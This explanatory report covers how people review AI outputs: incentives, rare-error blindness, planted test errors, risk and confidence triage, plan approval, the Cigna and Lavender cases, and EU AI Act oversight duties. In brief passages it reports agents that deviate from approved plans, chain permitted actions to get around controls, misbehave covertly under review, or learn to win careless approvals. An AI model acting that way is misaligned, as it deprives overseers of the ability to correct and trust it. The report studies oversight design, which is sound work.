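Both bonuses made people rely on the AI much less, but they barely changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy differences as statistically significant after giving more weight to participants with more precise results. Yet the differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, normally too small to distinguish from chance with 60 people in each group. The targeted bonus looks more useful on the images where people tend to do better than the AI, where accuracy was 57.3% with the bonus and 49.9% without any bonus.

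With the targeted bonus, people worked more slowly and got about one fewer answer right in the same five minutes (last row, accuracy multiplied by the number of images finished). For a reviewer with a queue, the bonus is worthwhile only if unfinished items can wait.

Some people collected the flat bonus without doing the work, by choosing to solve an image themselves and then entering the AI's answer. The rate of matching answers was 45% with the flat bonus and 17% without it. Some of these people had presumably reached the same answer on their own, but one participant said that when they were sure and agreed with the AI, "I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment". The benefits office would have the same problem if it paid officials for every draft they claimed to have checked independently.

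Paying for each caught error can reward skimming, even though it seems safer. Suppose a contractor earns £1 per draft, and 2% of drafts are wrong. As in the earlier examples, a three-minute check finds half the errors and a one-minute skim finds a quarter.

| In one hour | Full check | Skim |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts reviewed | 20 | 60 |
| Pay per draft | £20 | £60 |
| Errors caught | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Errors missed | 0.2 | 0.9 |

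The skimmer catches more errors per hour by seeing more drafts, so a bonus for each catch would widen the pay gap. A charge for each missed error would narrow it, because the skimmer misses 0.7 more per hour. The charge would have to exceed £57 to make full checks pay better. If only one missed error in ten is discovered, it would have to exceed £570, which few contractors would accept. Paying by the hour removes the £40 advantage of skimming without any charge, but it gives the contractor no particular reason to check carefully.

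### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers who want to find errors still miss more of them when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

Experts also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted mammograms with known cancers into radiologists' ordinary screening work. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when they read the cases as a test set in which half the women had cancer. The reasons probably also apply to reviewing an AI's draft, though the exact rates won't, because reading a draft isn't a visual search.

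When people rarely find anything, they stop searching sooner. They also want stronger evidence before they report a problem, which in signal detection terms means their criterion rises even if their sensitivity stays the same.

A higher criterion can be rational. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a missed error and a false rejection as equally bad. If half of the outputs are wrong, the best criterion gives a catch rate of 84% and a false rejection rate of 16%. If 2% are wrong, the best criterion gives a catch rate of only 17%, with almost no false rejections, even though the reviewer is just as perceptive. When errors are rare, most doubtful-looking outputs are correct, so rejecting them usually adds a mistake.

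Penalizing missed errors more heavily lowers the reviewer's criterion for rejecting an output again. If the reviewer treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false rejection, the catch rate returns to 84% even when only 2% of outputs are wrong. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer then catches about 17 of the 20 errors instead of 3, but also rejects about 155 correct outputs instead of 2. A reviewer whose manager punishes misses and ignores false rejections will reject anything doubtful and leave someone else to deal with the delay. That may be right for commands that could delete a database, but in benefits decisions the official's caution would delay help to applicants.

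Penalties therefore need to cover both kinds of mistake, in proportion to the harm each causes. They work better alongside measures that improve reviewers' ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones (d′), such as evidence that is quick to check, because without a higher d′ penalties only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can plant errors so that reviewers encounter them more often. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software shows that the threat was a test, and the screener can look at the real bag again. If the screener clears the bag, the software shows that they missed a test item.

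Planted threats give screeners something to find and immediate feedback that real threats rarely provide. They also let the airport estimate each screener's catch rate. It is much harder to show that they help screeners find real weapons, because real weapons are too rare for a good comparison. The best support comes from a laboratory study, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), in which Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people keep a better threshold for reporting a target afterwards, when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

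For the benefits office, planting errors would involve five steps:

1. Take a draft whose correct award is known.
2. Insert a mistake that the AI has really made before, such as using the wrong year's payslip.
3. Put the draft in the queue so that it looks like any other.
4. Block it from reaching an applicant, whatever the official decides.
5. Tell the official the result straight away, and record it.

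Anthropic took the same precaution as in step 4 when it planted dangerous commands among its testers' permission prompts. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment measured testers' attention and couldn't do much to maintain it.

Suppose an official reviews 80 real drafts a day, of which 1.6 are wrong on average, and the office adds four drafts with planted errors. The share of wrong drafts rises from 2% to 6.7%. In the expected-cost model, the official gained 5 from a check and lost 6 by making it on a busy day. If missing a planted error means a loss of 100 for the official, through embarrassment and a conversation with the manager, the gain from a check rises to about 7.1, so the official has reason to resume checking. The planted drafts add 12 minutes of work a day, at three minutes each.

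Four planted errors a day also add up to 80 in a working month. If the official catches half of them, the office can estimate the catch rate to within about 11 percentage points. The office could learn almost nothing from a single day's results, so a manager who reacted to them would mostly be rewarding or punishing luck.

Officials may start to look for the planted drafts. If every planted draft uses the wrong payslip, they can check the payslip's date and ignore everything else. Their measured catch rate might reach 95% while they miss most errors in rent or household size. Small clues, such as an unusual file name, can also reveal which drafts are planted. Using many kinds of past errors makes the planted drafts harder to spot.

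Officials who find a real error may also assume it is a test. If they reject the AI's output without reporting the error, nobody investigates why the AI went wrong. Immediate feedback helps because officials who see no "this was a test" message after a rejection know that the error may be real.

Planted errors make the AI look less accurate than it is. An official who sees errors in 6.7% of drafts may start to reject more correct ones, so the office should track false rejections as well as caught errors. It should also exclude planted drafts from any figures on the AI's accuracy.

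Managers probably worry most about losing their staff's trust. Officials who learn by accident that their employer has been secretly testing them may resent it, especially if missed tests affect their pay. The office can announce the programme without saying which drafts are tests. It could also use the results only for training in the first few months, though officials would then have less to lose by missing a test and so less incentive to check.

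### Who takes the blame for agreeing or disagreeing

Penalties for missed errors won't work if reviewers can blame the software. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that a draft is wrong. If the official signs a wrong draft, the blame costs A. If the official rejects a correct one, the blame costs R. The official does better by rejecting when

p × A > (1 − p) × R, or p > R / (A + R).

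If the official expects the same penalty for signing a wrong draft as for rejecting a correct one, the official rejects any draft that is more likely wrong than right. If managers forgive mistakes that followed the AI but question every departure from it, the penalty for rejecting a correct draft might be four times as large. The official then signs unless at least 80% sure that the draft is wrong.

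A change in Kentucky's bail law offers evidence that blame might work this way. After an arrest there, an official phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. In 2011, the state already used a 12-question checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The checklist scored defendants from 0 to 24, and judges could hear whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). It was far simpler than modern AI, but it put judges in a position similar to that of someone reviewing an AI's advice.

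In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The scoring stayed the same, so judges who already knew a defendant's risk level learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. If recommendations worked only by conveying information, those judges would have made the same decisions as before.

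*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Lenient decisions (those without money bail) rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, from a base of 31%.

Albright also compared defendants on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk. Those with 13 and 14 points are very similar, but only those with 13 received a recommendation. After the law, defendants just below the boundary were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive a lenient decision. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because defendants just above the boundary tended to have slightly more serious records. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points as the apparent effect of the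 recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Since only 16% of defendants just above the line received lenient decisions, this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

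Albright also examined people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a label to see that these defendants were low-risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 points for them too.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone without money bail takes the blame if that person commits a crime, whereas nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. The recommendation protected judges because, as Albright told McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

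The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody measured how much blame judges expected. Judges may have thought it their duty to defer to the legislature, or taken the recommendation as a sign of what their colleagues considered normal. They also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, and although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough, even that small effort favours agreement. Albright's method separates the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction, but all of these explanations concern the recommendation.

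The effect was also smaller in absolute terms than "30% to 40%" may suggest. Most defendants near the boundary still had to post money. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also found that judges overrode the tools at high rates. Kentucky's result is therefore good evidence that a recommendation can matter in itself, but it doesn't show that judges usually follow one.

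For the benefits office, one option is to show officials the AI's findings without a recommended decision, so that they can't use a recommendation as an excuse. Another is to hold approvals and rejections to the same standard. If a manager examines a random sample of both and judges whether each decision was reasonable given what the official could see, A and R move closer together. The office could also promise not to penalise officials for mistaken rejections if they had pointed to specific evidence, which would not protect someone who rejects drafts at random.

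### When disagreement makes decisions worse

Reviewers who disagree with an algorithm more often don't necessarily make better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States who often overrode a risk algorithm. For each judge, they compared the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested with the share that would have done so if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. This keeps a lenient judge from looking worse just for releasing more people.

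The comparison is difficult because nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers used the behavior of defendants released by more lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

Overall, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and rearrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than chance.

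The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the court's records, so override rates would not have shown which judges were good at overriding. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The others also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

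These results apply best to AI systems that predict the future, because a judge can't look up whether a defendant will return to court. An official who suspects that a draft uses the wrong payslip can check the payslip. Disagreement based on such evidence should be right much more often than a hunch about a stranger. For predictions, an organisation that makes disagreement safer also needs to track how overrides turn out and tell each reviewer their results. In bail cases that feedback will be incomplete, since a judge who jails someone against the algorithm's advice never learns whether the person would have come back.

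## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

Reviewers can run out of time even when they have every reason to check. An organisation can instead have them review fewer outputs and spend longer on each. This can stop more harmful outputs than a quick look at everything, provided the organisation picks the right outputs to review.

### Two hours for 400 actions

Suppose an AI agent takes 400 actions a day, 8 of them harmful, and a reviewer has two hours to check them. If the reviewer divides the time equally, each action gets 18 seconds. Assuming the reviewer catches 14% of harmful actions at that pace, they stop about one a day.

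Now suppose software ranks the actions by risk and sends only the top 40 to the reviewer, who has three minutes for each. If the 40 include 80% of the harmful actions and the reviewer catches 60% of those, the reviewer stops about four. The other 360 actions go ahead unreviewed, and one or two of them are harmful.

| What the reviewer checks | Harmful actions reviewed | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that go ahead |
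|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 actions, for 18 seconds each | 8 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| 40 actions, including 80% of the harmful ones | 6.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 40 actions, including 23% of the harmful ones | 1.8 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| 40 actions picked at random | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The advantage disappears if the ranking is poor. Reviewing a selection stops more harmful actions only when

r × k₁ > k₀,

where r is the share of harmful actions that the ranking sends to the reviewer, k₁ is the catch rate for the longer check, and k₀ is the catch rate for the quick one. Here r must be above 0.14 / 0.6, or about 23%. A random choice of 40 would include 10% of the harmful actions, so the software has to do more than twice as well as chance.

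The extra time also has to help the reviewer catch a larger share of the harmful actions they check. If the screen doesn't show what is wrong with an action, and a three-minute check still catches only 15% of the harmful ones, the reviewer stops slightly fewer of them overall than with a quick look at everything.

A good ranking also makes harmful actions more common among those the reviewer sees. They make up 16% of the 40 reviewed actions, compared with 2% of the full 400. This helps because people miss a smaller share of problems when problems are more common, as the mammogram experiment described earlier showed.

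According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), reviewers can properly review every output only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the minutes each one needs for proper review, and C is the minutes reviewers have. At three minutes each, the agent's 400 actions would need 1,200 minutes, and the reviewer has 120. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that groups of agents can overload oversight faster than people can intervene.

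Sending a person more actions to review can make a system less safe. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action until requests reached a limit, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request. With a limit of 25 requests, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything, and 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions.

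Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows how extra review could backfire but not how often it does. The best share was as high as 64% probably because the software ranked these deliberately difficult actions badly. A weak ranking makes it risky to leave many actions out. Selecting cases does have some experimental support, though. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test with covertly misbehaving agents in which targeted review detected more misbehavior than reviewing everything did.

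### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

One way to rank actions for review is by expected harm, which is the chance that an action is wrong multiplied by the damage it would do. An action with a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of damage has an expected harm of 10, so it ranks above an action with a 20% chance of causing 10 units, which has an expected harm of 2.

The damage an error does depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. A later check may be enough for a file moved to the wrong folder, as it may be for emergency releases of benefits, but not for a file emailed to a stranger.

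This method leaves small, reversible actions unreviewed, and their harm can add up. An agent that overpays 300 people by £5 each loses £1,500, although no single payment would rank highly. A limit on the total would help with the payments. For example, the agent could stop and ask once its unreviewed payments reach £500. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also points out that a series of actions can get around a control even when each one is permitted.

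People may also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but an organisation still has to decide whose tolerance for risk the ranking should follow.

Few products ranked actions this way in early 2026. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April. Sixteen let users set boundaries (such as which folders the agent could touch), 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 accepted written rules. They found none that assessed each action's risk to decide whether to ask for approval. Claude Code's automatic classifier comes close, although it usually blocks a doubtful action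 instead of asking the user.

The survey describes a trade-off between protection and effort. Approving every sensitive action protects users well in principle but takes the most attention. Boundaries take less, but they tend to widen, because each click on "always allow" adds a permission and only two of the 21 products had any way of narrowing an agent's permissions. A research system that asked only about risky actions stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments, with a 2% loss of usefulness, so the trade-off may be less severe than current products suggest.

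### Sorting by the AI's confidence

Many AI systems can estimate how likely their answers are to be right. An organisation can let the confident answers through and send the uncertain ones to a person.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested this on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In the first stage, 1,501 people in the US judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. The researchers had calibrated the estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

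People put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certain to be true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true. They would have been right more often if they had simply accepted its confident answers, but they didn't, mainly because they trusted their own information too much.

The researchers used these results to work out the best policy, then tested it and four others on new participants. The table shows four of the five, with the AI's own accuracy for comparison.

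| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A person who doesn't see the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| A person who sees the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise a person who doesn't see its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise a person who sees its estimate | 74.9% |

Under the best policy, the AI decided alone when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest. Showing people the estimate in those uncertain cases made no significant difference. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements between the AI and people, not from having them work together on the same statement.

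The benefit shrinks as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the best policy would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The share of statements sent to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over the AI alone fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. This prediction assumes that people respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to the old one's, and it counts every error equally. Human review may still be worthwhile for the few decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, which is a reason to sort by stakes as well as confidence.

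Reviewers could also see every case but spend longer on those where the AI's confidence is low. The second experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* tested this with 479 people, who again predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers withheld three useful facts from the AI so that people had something to add. Some participants had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, while others had about 18 seconds for every prediction.

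Extra time alone made little difference. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, participants with 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for those with 18 seconds. A third group, which had 25 seconds and was also told that the AI's confidence was low, was right 43.8% of the time. No group saw the confidence label without the change in timing, so the label alone may explain the third group's higher accuracy. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group.

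Participants who got more time without an explanation also agreed less often with the AI's confident predictions. The researchers suggest that spending so long on the AI's weakest cases made the AI look worse than it was. Software that sends reviewers only the doubtful outputs could have the same effect unless it shows them how it selects those outputs.

An accurate AI can still be bad at signalling its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The ranking of which cases to review can also get worse when the cases are unfamiliar to the AI. *PairAudit* (2026) improved this ranking on network-attack data that included new types of attack. In one scenario, the same amount of review then corrected about 1,890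 errors instead of 1,100.

### Errors the AI is sure about

The main objection to sorting by confidence is that nobody reviews the AI's confident errors. The accuracy figures in the fact-checking study imply that, under the best policy, the AI was wrong on roughly 15% of the statements it decided alone. A manager who looked only at the reviewed statements would not see those errors.

Sending those statements to people wouldn't necessarily have helped, since people did worse than the AI on its confident answers. One reason may be that a student record that misleads the AI can mislead a person too. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, participants working without AI were right on 61.8% of the cases that the AI got wrong while unsure, but on only 29.8% of those it got wrong while confident. Still, an organisation needs to know how many confident errors the AI makes, because the AI's confidence may become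 less reliable without anyone noticing.

A person can estimate the error rate among outputs that the ranking would let through by checking a random sample of them. This check stops few errors itself, because nearly all of those outputs still go unreviewed.

The rarer the errors, the more random checks it takes to find one. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), if a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. In the 400-action example, 1.6 of the 360 unreviewed actions are harmful, or 0.44%. At that rate, a 99% chance of finding one would take about 1,030 checks, which is more than 100 working days at ten checks a day, even if the reviewer recognised every harmful action.

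A smaller sample can still give warning that the ranking has failed. Ten checks a day come to 200 in a working month. Those checks should find about one harmful action if the ranking sends 80% of harmful actions to the reviewer, and three or four if it sends only 23%. Chance could hide that difference in any one month, but probably not for half a year.

If the ten checks come out of the reviewer's 40, the reviewer would catch at most about one fewer harmful action a day, and the loss would be smaller if most harmful actions are near the top of the ranking. The organisation could instead have someone else do the checks after the actions have taken effect. It can test a ranking faster by planting errors among the outputs before the software sorts them.

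### Approving a plan instead of each step

Many agents can write a plan before they start. A person who approves the plan makes one decision instead of dozens, and can correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that people take plans more seriously than individual requests.

Plan review can still be shallow. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who work with coding agents. Six skimmed plans, limited how long they spent on them or moved straight past them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result.

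Accepting a plan quickly is reasonable if a proper check follows. One person spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line. Another barely reviewed the finished code because the plan had already described the changes, which left no protection if the agent departed from the plan.

Plan approval leaves the agent's work itself unreviewed. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 runs by programming agents that found the agents frequently deviated from the plans they were given. Software could reduce this risk by comparing each action with the plan. For example, if the plan lists three folders to change, the agent would have to ask before changing a fourth.

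Felder and colleagues also built a tool that makes plans easier to question. It lists the plan's assumptions, shows the evidence for each one, and attaches tests that the finished work must pass. Sixteen developers used both this tool and an ordinary planning mode. With the new tool, they felt more in control and asked for more changes to what the software should do and how to verify it, but they also took longer. These are signs of engagement, and don't by themselves show that the developers found more errors. The tool also treats an assumption as accepted unless the developer rejects it. The researchers chose this default to avoid many confirmations that people would click through, but it means an assumption nobody read looks the same as one somebody checked.

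### Reviewing before the results are visible

People who know the result may approve a weak method because they like the answer. An organisation can avoid this by having someone approve the method before seeing the result.

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a version of this on AI-assisted social science. A person had to approve the research question, then the method for establishing cause and effect, and finally publication. The first two approvals came before any results. Of 100 research runs organised this way, 16% had a critical failure, such as an impossible question or an invented reference, compared with 72% of 100 runs in which the AI worked through every stage without approval.

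Human review accounts for only part of this difference. The runs with approvals also used fixed programs to prepare the data and calculate results, while in the other runs the AI wrote its own code. Another 80 runs suggest that the approvals and the fixed programs each helped. Still, 35% of runs with both lacked a credible method for showing cause and effect.

Early review doesn't cover the later work, and it misses problems that show up only in the results. An official who approves a formula for calculating benefits may see nothing wrong with it until it awards one family £40,000 a month. Early approval therefore needs a later check on the results, as in Zhu and colleagues' third approval.

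### Reviewers who check everything anyway

All these methods require reviewers to leave some outputs unchecked, which doesn't come naturally to experts who used to do the work themselves. In the grading exercise described earlier, most of Faas and colleagues' 12 participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. One said the layout had brought back old habits because the answers looked like the exams they used to grade.

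After discussing what had gone wrong, all four groups wanted to sort the answers and check only some of them. They suggested starting with answers where the AI was least confident, those given full marks or none, and those that decided whether a student passed. Some participants preferred to pick the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which is a poor way to find errors.

Two groups that designed their own screens left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer and provided a single button to finish the whole review, to avoid encouraging people to grade everything again. Nobody tested whether these designs would help reviewers find more errors.

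Checking everything can also be a reasonable response to unclear responsibility. One participant said that somebody had to be responsible for each grade, and it couldn't be the AI. If the benefits office blames an official for any wrong decision, including those the software never sent for review, the official has good reason to check every decision. An organisation that wants people to review a tenth of the outputs therefore has to accept responsibility for the other nine tenths.

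## Who sets the defaults, the pace and the rules

The benefits official can't decide to review only a tenth of the drafts, relax the hourly target or change what the software does when time runs out. The vendor designs the screen and chooses the starting mode. The agency decides how many officials to employ and how many drafts each must finish, and a better screen won't help much if that leaves 20 seconds a draft. Legislators and regulators set the minimum that the vendor and the agency must do.

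### Who gains from faster approval

A vendor that charges by use has a reason to set defaults that limit interruptions, just as the seller in the insurance experiment gained from the default. Approval requests also irritate users, who may switch to a competitor's product. But the vendor shares some of its customers' interests, since it will probably lose a customer if its agent deletes their database.

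Vendors may also unintentionally train their agents to win careless approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this could happen. A tired reviewer approves a confident summary that is easy to skim. The company counts the approval as a success and uses it in training, so the agent produces more summaries of that kind, which make the next reviewer less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk, not as something they have observed in a product.

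Employers save on wages when staff spend less time on review. Suppose the benefits agency receives 800 drafts a day, 2% of them wrong, and pays officials £20 an hour. As in earlier examples, officials find half the errors if they check each draft for three minutes and a quarter if they skim it for one.

| | Full check | Skim |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of review a day | 40 | 13.3 |
| Wages a day | £800 | £267 |
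| Wrong decisions that go out | 8 | 12 |

Skimming saves £533 a day and lets four more errors through. If each error does £500 of harm, the total harm is £2,000, so full checks are worth the money. But if only one error in ten comes to light and the agency pays only for those, it pays £200 a day on average and is still £333 better off. The agency has the same incentive to hurry its officials as an official has to hurry through a draft, because in both cases someone else bears most of the harm.

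Governments gain too, because they run many of these systems themselves and want shorter queues and smaller budgets. Promising that a person will check each decision also helps them introduce a controversial system.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets lead officials to accept AI output routinely instead of scrutinizing it, and that this can be a reasonable response. It is an opinion piece, but its argument fits the expected-cost model.

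### Cases where reviewers had little time

The US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company would pay for. When they didn't match, one of its doctors signed a denial. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the ProPublica and Capitol Forum journalists Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing denials in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

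At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors didn't review most of these claims individually. By default, the system nominally held each denial until a doctor signed it, but the signature no longer served as a check.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and speeds up payments to doctors. It also says the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. A patient may still have to pay the bill, though. The case doesn't show how much the screen contributed. Batch signing made fast denials possible, but the doctors might have been nearly as quick with single claims if their managers had expected the same output.

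*'Lavender'* (2024), by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, describes a similar problem in military targeting. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham, in the article published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army used its output to choose whom to bomb in Gaza. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the officers, the main check was that the target was a man, although the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

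The Israeli military disputes this account. It denies using AI to identify militants, describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says that analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is accurate, the content of the check mattered as much as its length. Confirming that a target was male would expose an error only if the system had marked a woman. It couldn't reveal that a man was a civilian, even if the officer spent five minutes on it. The officers attributed the pace to pressure from above for more targets, and their accounts include little about what the software showed them or did by default.

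Figures on the pace of strikes aided by the US military's Maven system are easy to misread. *How Trump's Iran War Was Betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran that began in February 2026. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but people may have had much longer to decide on each one. If 100 teams had worked in parallel, each could have spent well over two hours on a target, and planners may have chosen many targets before the war.

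One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials quoted in the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir, which makes the software, says there is no evidence it was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). If outdated intelligence was the cause, more time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to find newer evidence. No public evidence shows whether a different screen would have changed the decision.

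### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers many decisions about benefits, jobs and credit, but not military systems. It divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For the benefits software, the vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

Article 14 covers design. Under the version in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

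- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context in which people use it.

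Article 14 adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because a second person who only countersigns the first one's decision adds little. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained.

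The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. If it has reason to think that normal use presents a serious risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. But the deployer remains free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum queue or a default for outputs that nobody reviews.

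These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were late. The new dates are:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems used in listed areas, such as employment, credit and public services (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
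| Systems that are regulated products or safety components of them, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that buys benefits software in 2026 and does not change its design could therefore use it for nearly four years before these duties apply.

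The Omnibus also weakened a duty that affects reviewers' training. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

### When a warning is enough to comply

Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this leaves a gap. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but automation bias can also depend on the workload, the training and whether anyone asks reviewers how they reached a decision, all of which the deployer controls.

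The duty also only requires providers to make awareness possible. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to display a notice. Suppose the vendor adds a banner to the benefits software, warning officials not to rely too much on the AI. The banner might make officials expect more errors, but it would not change a target that leaves them three minutes per draft or a screen that hides the payslip.

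One can read the Act more strictly. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so Laux and Ruschemeier think a provider should have to show that its measures work. They also argue that the "necessary support" in Article 26 plausibly includes helping reviewers guard against automation bias. A regulator who accepted this could object to an impossible workload without a change to the law. But this isn't explicit in the text, and the deployer can point to its freedom to organise its own resources.

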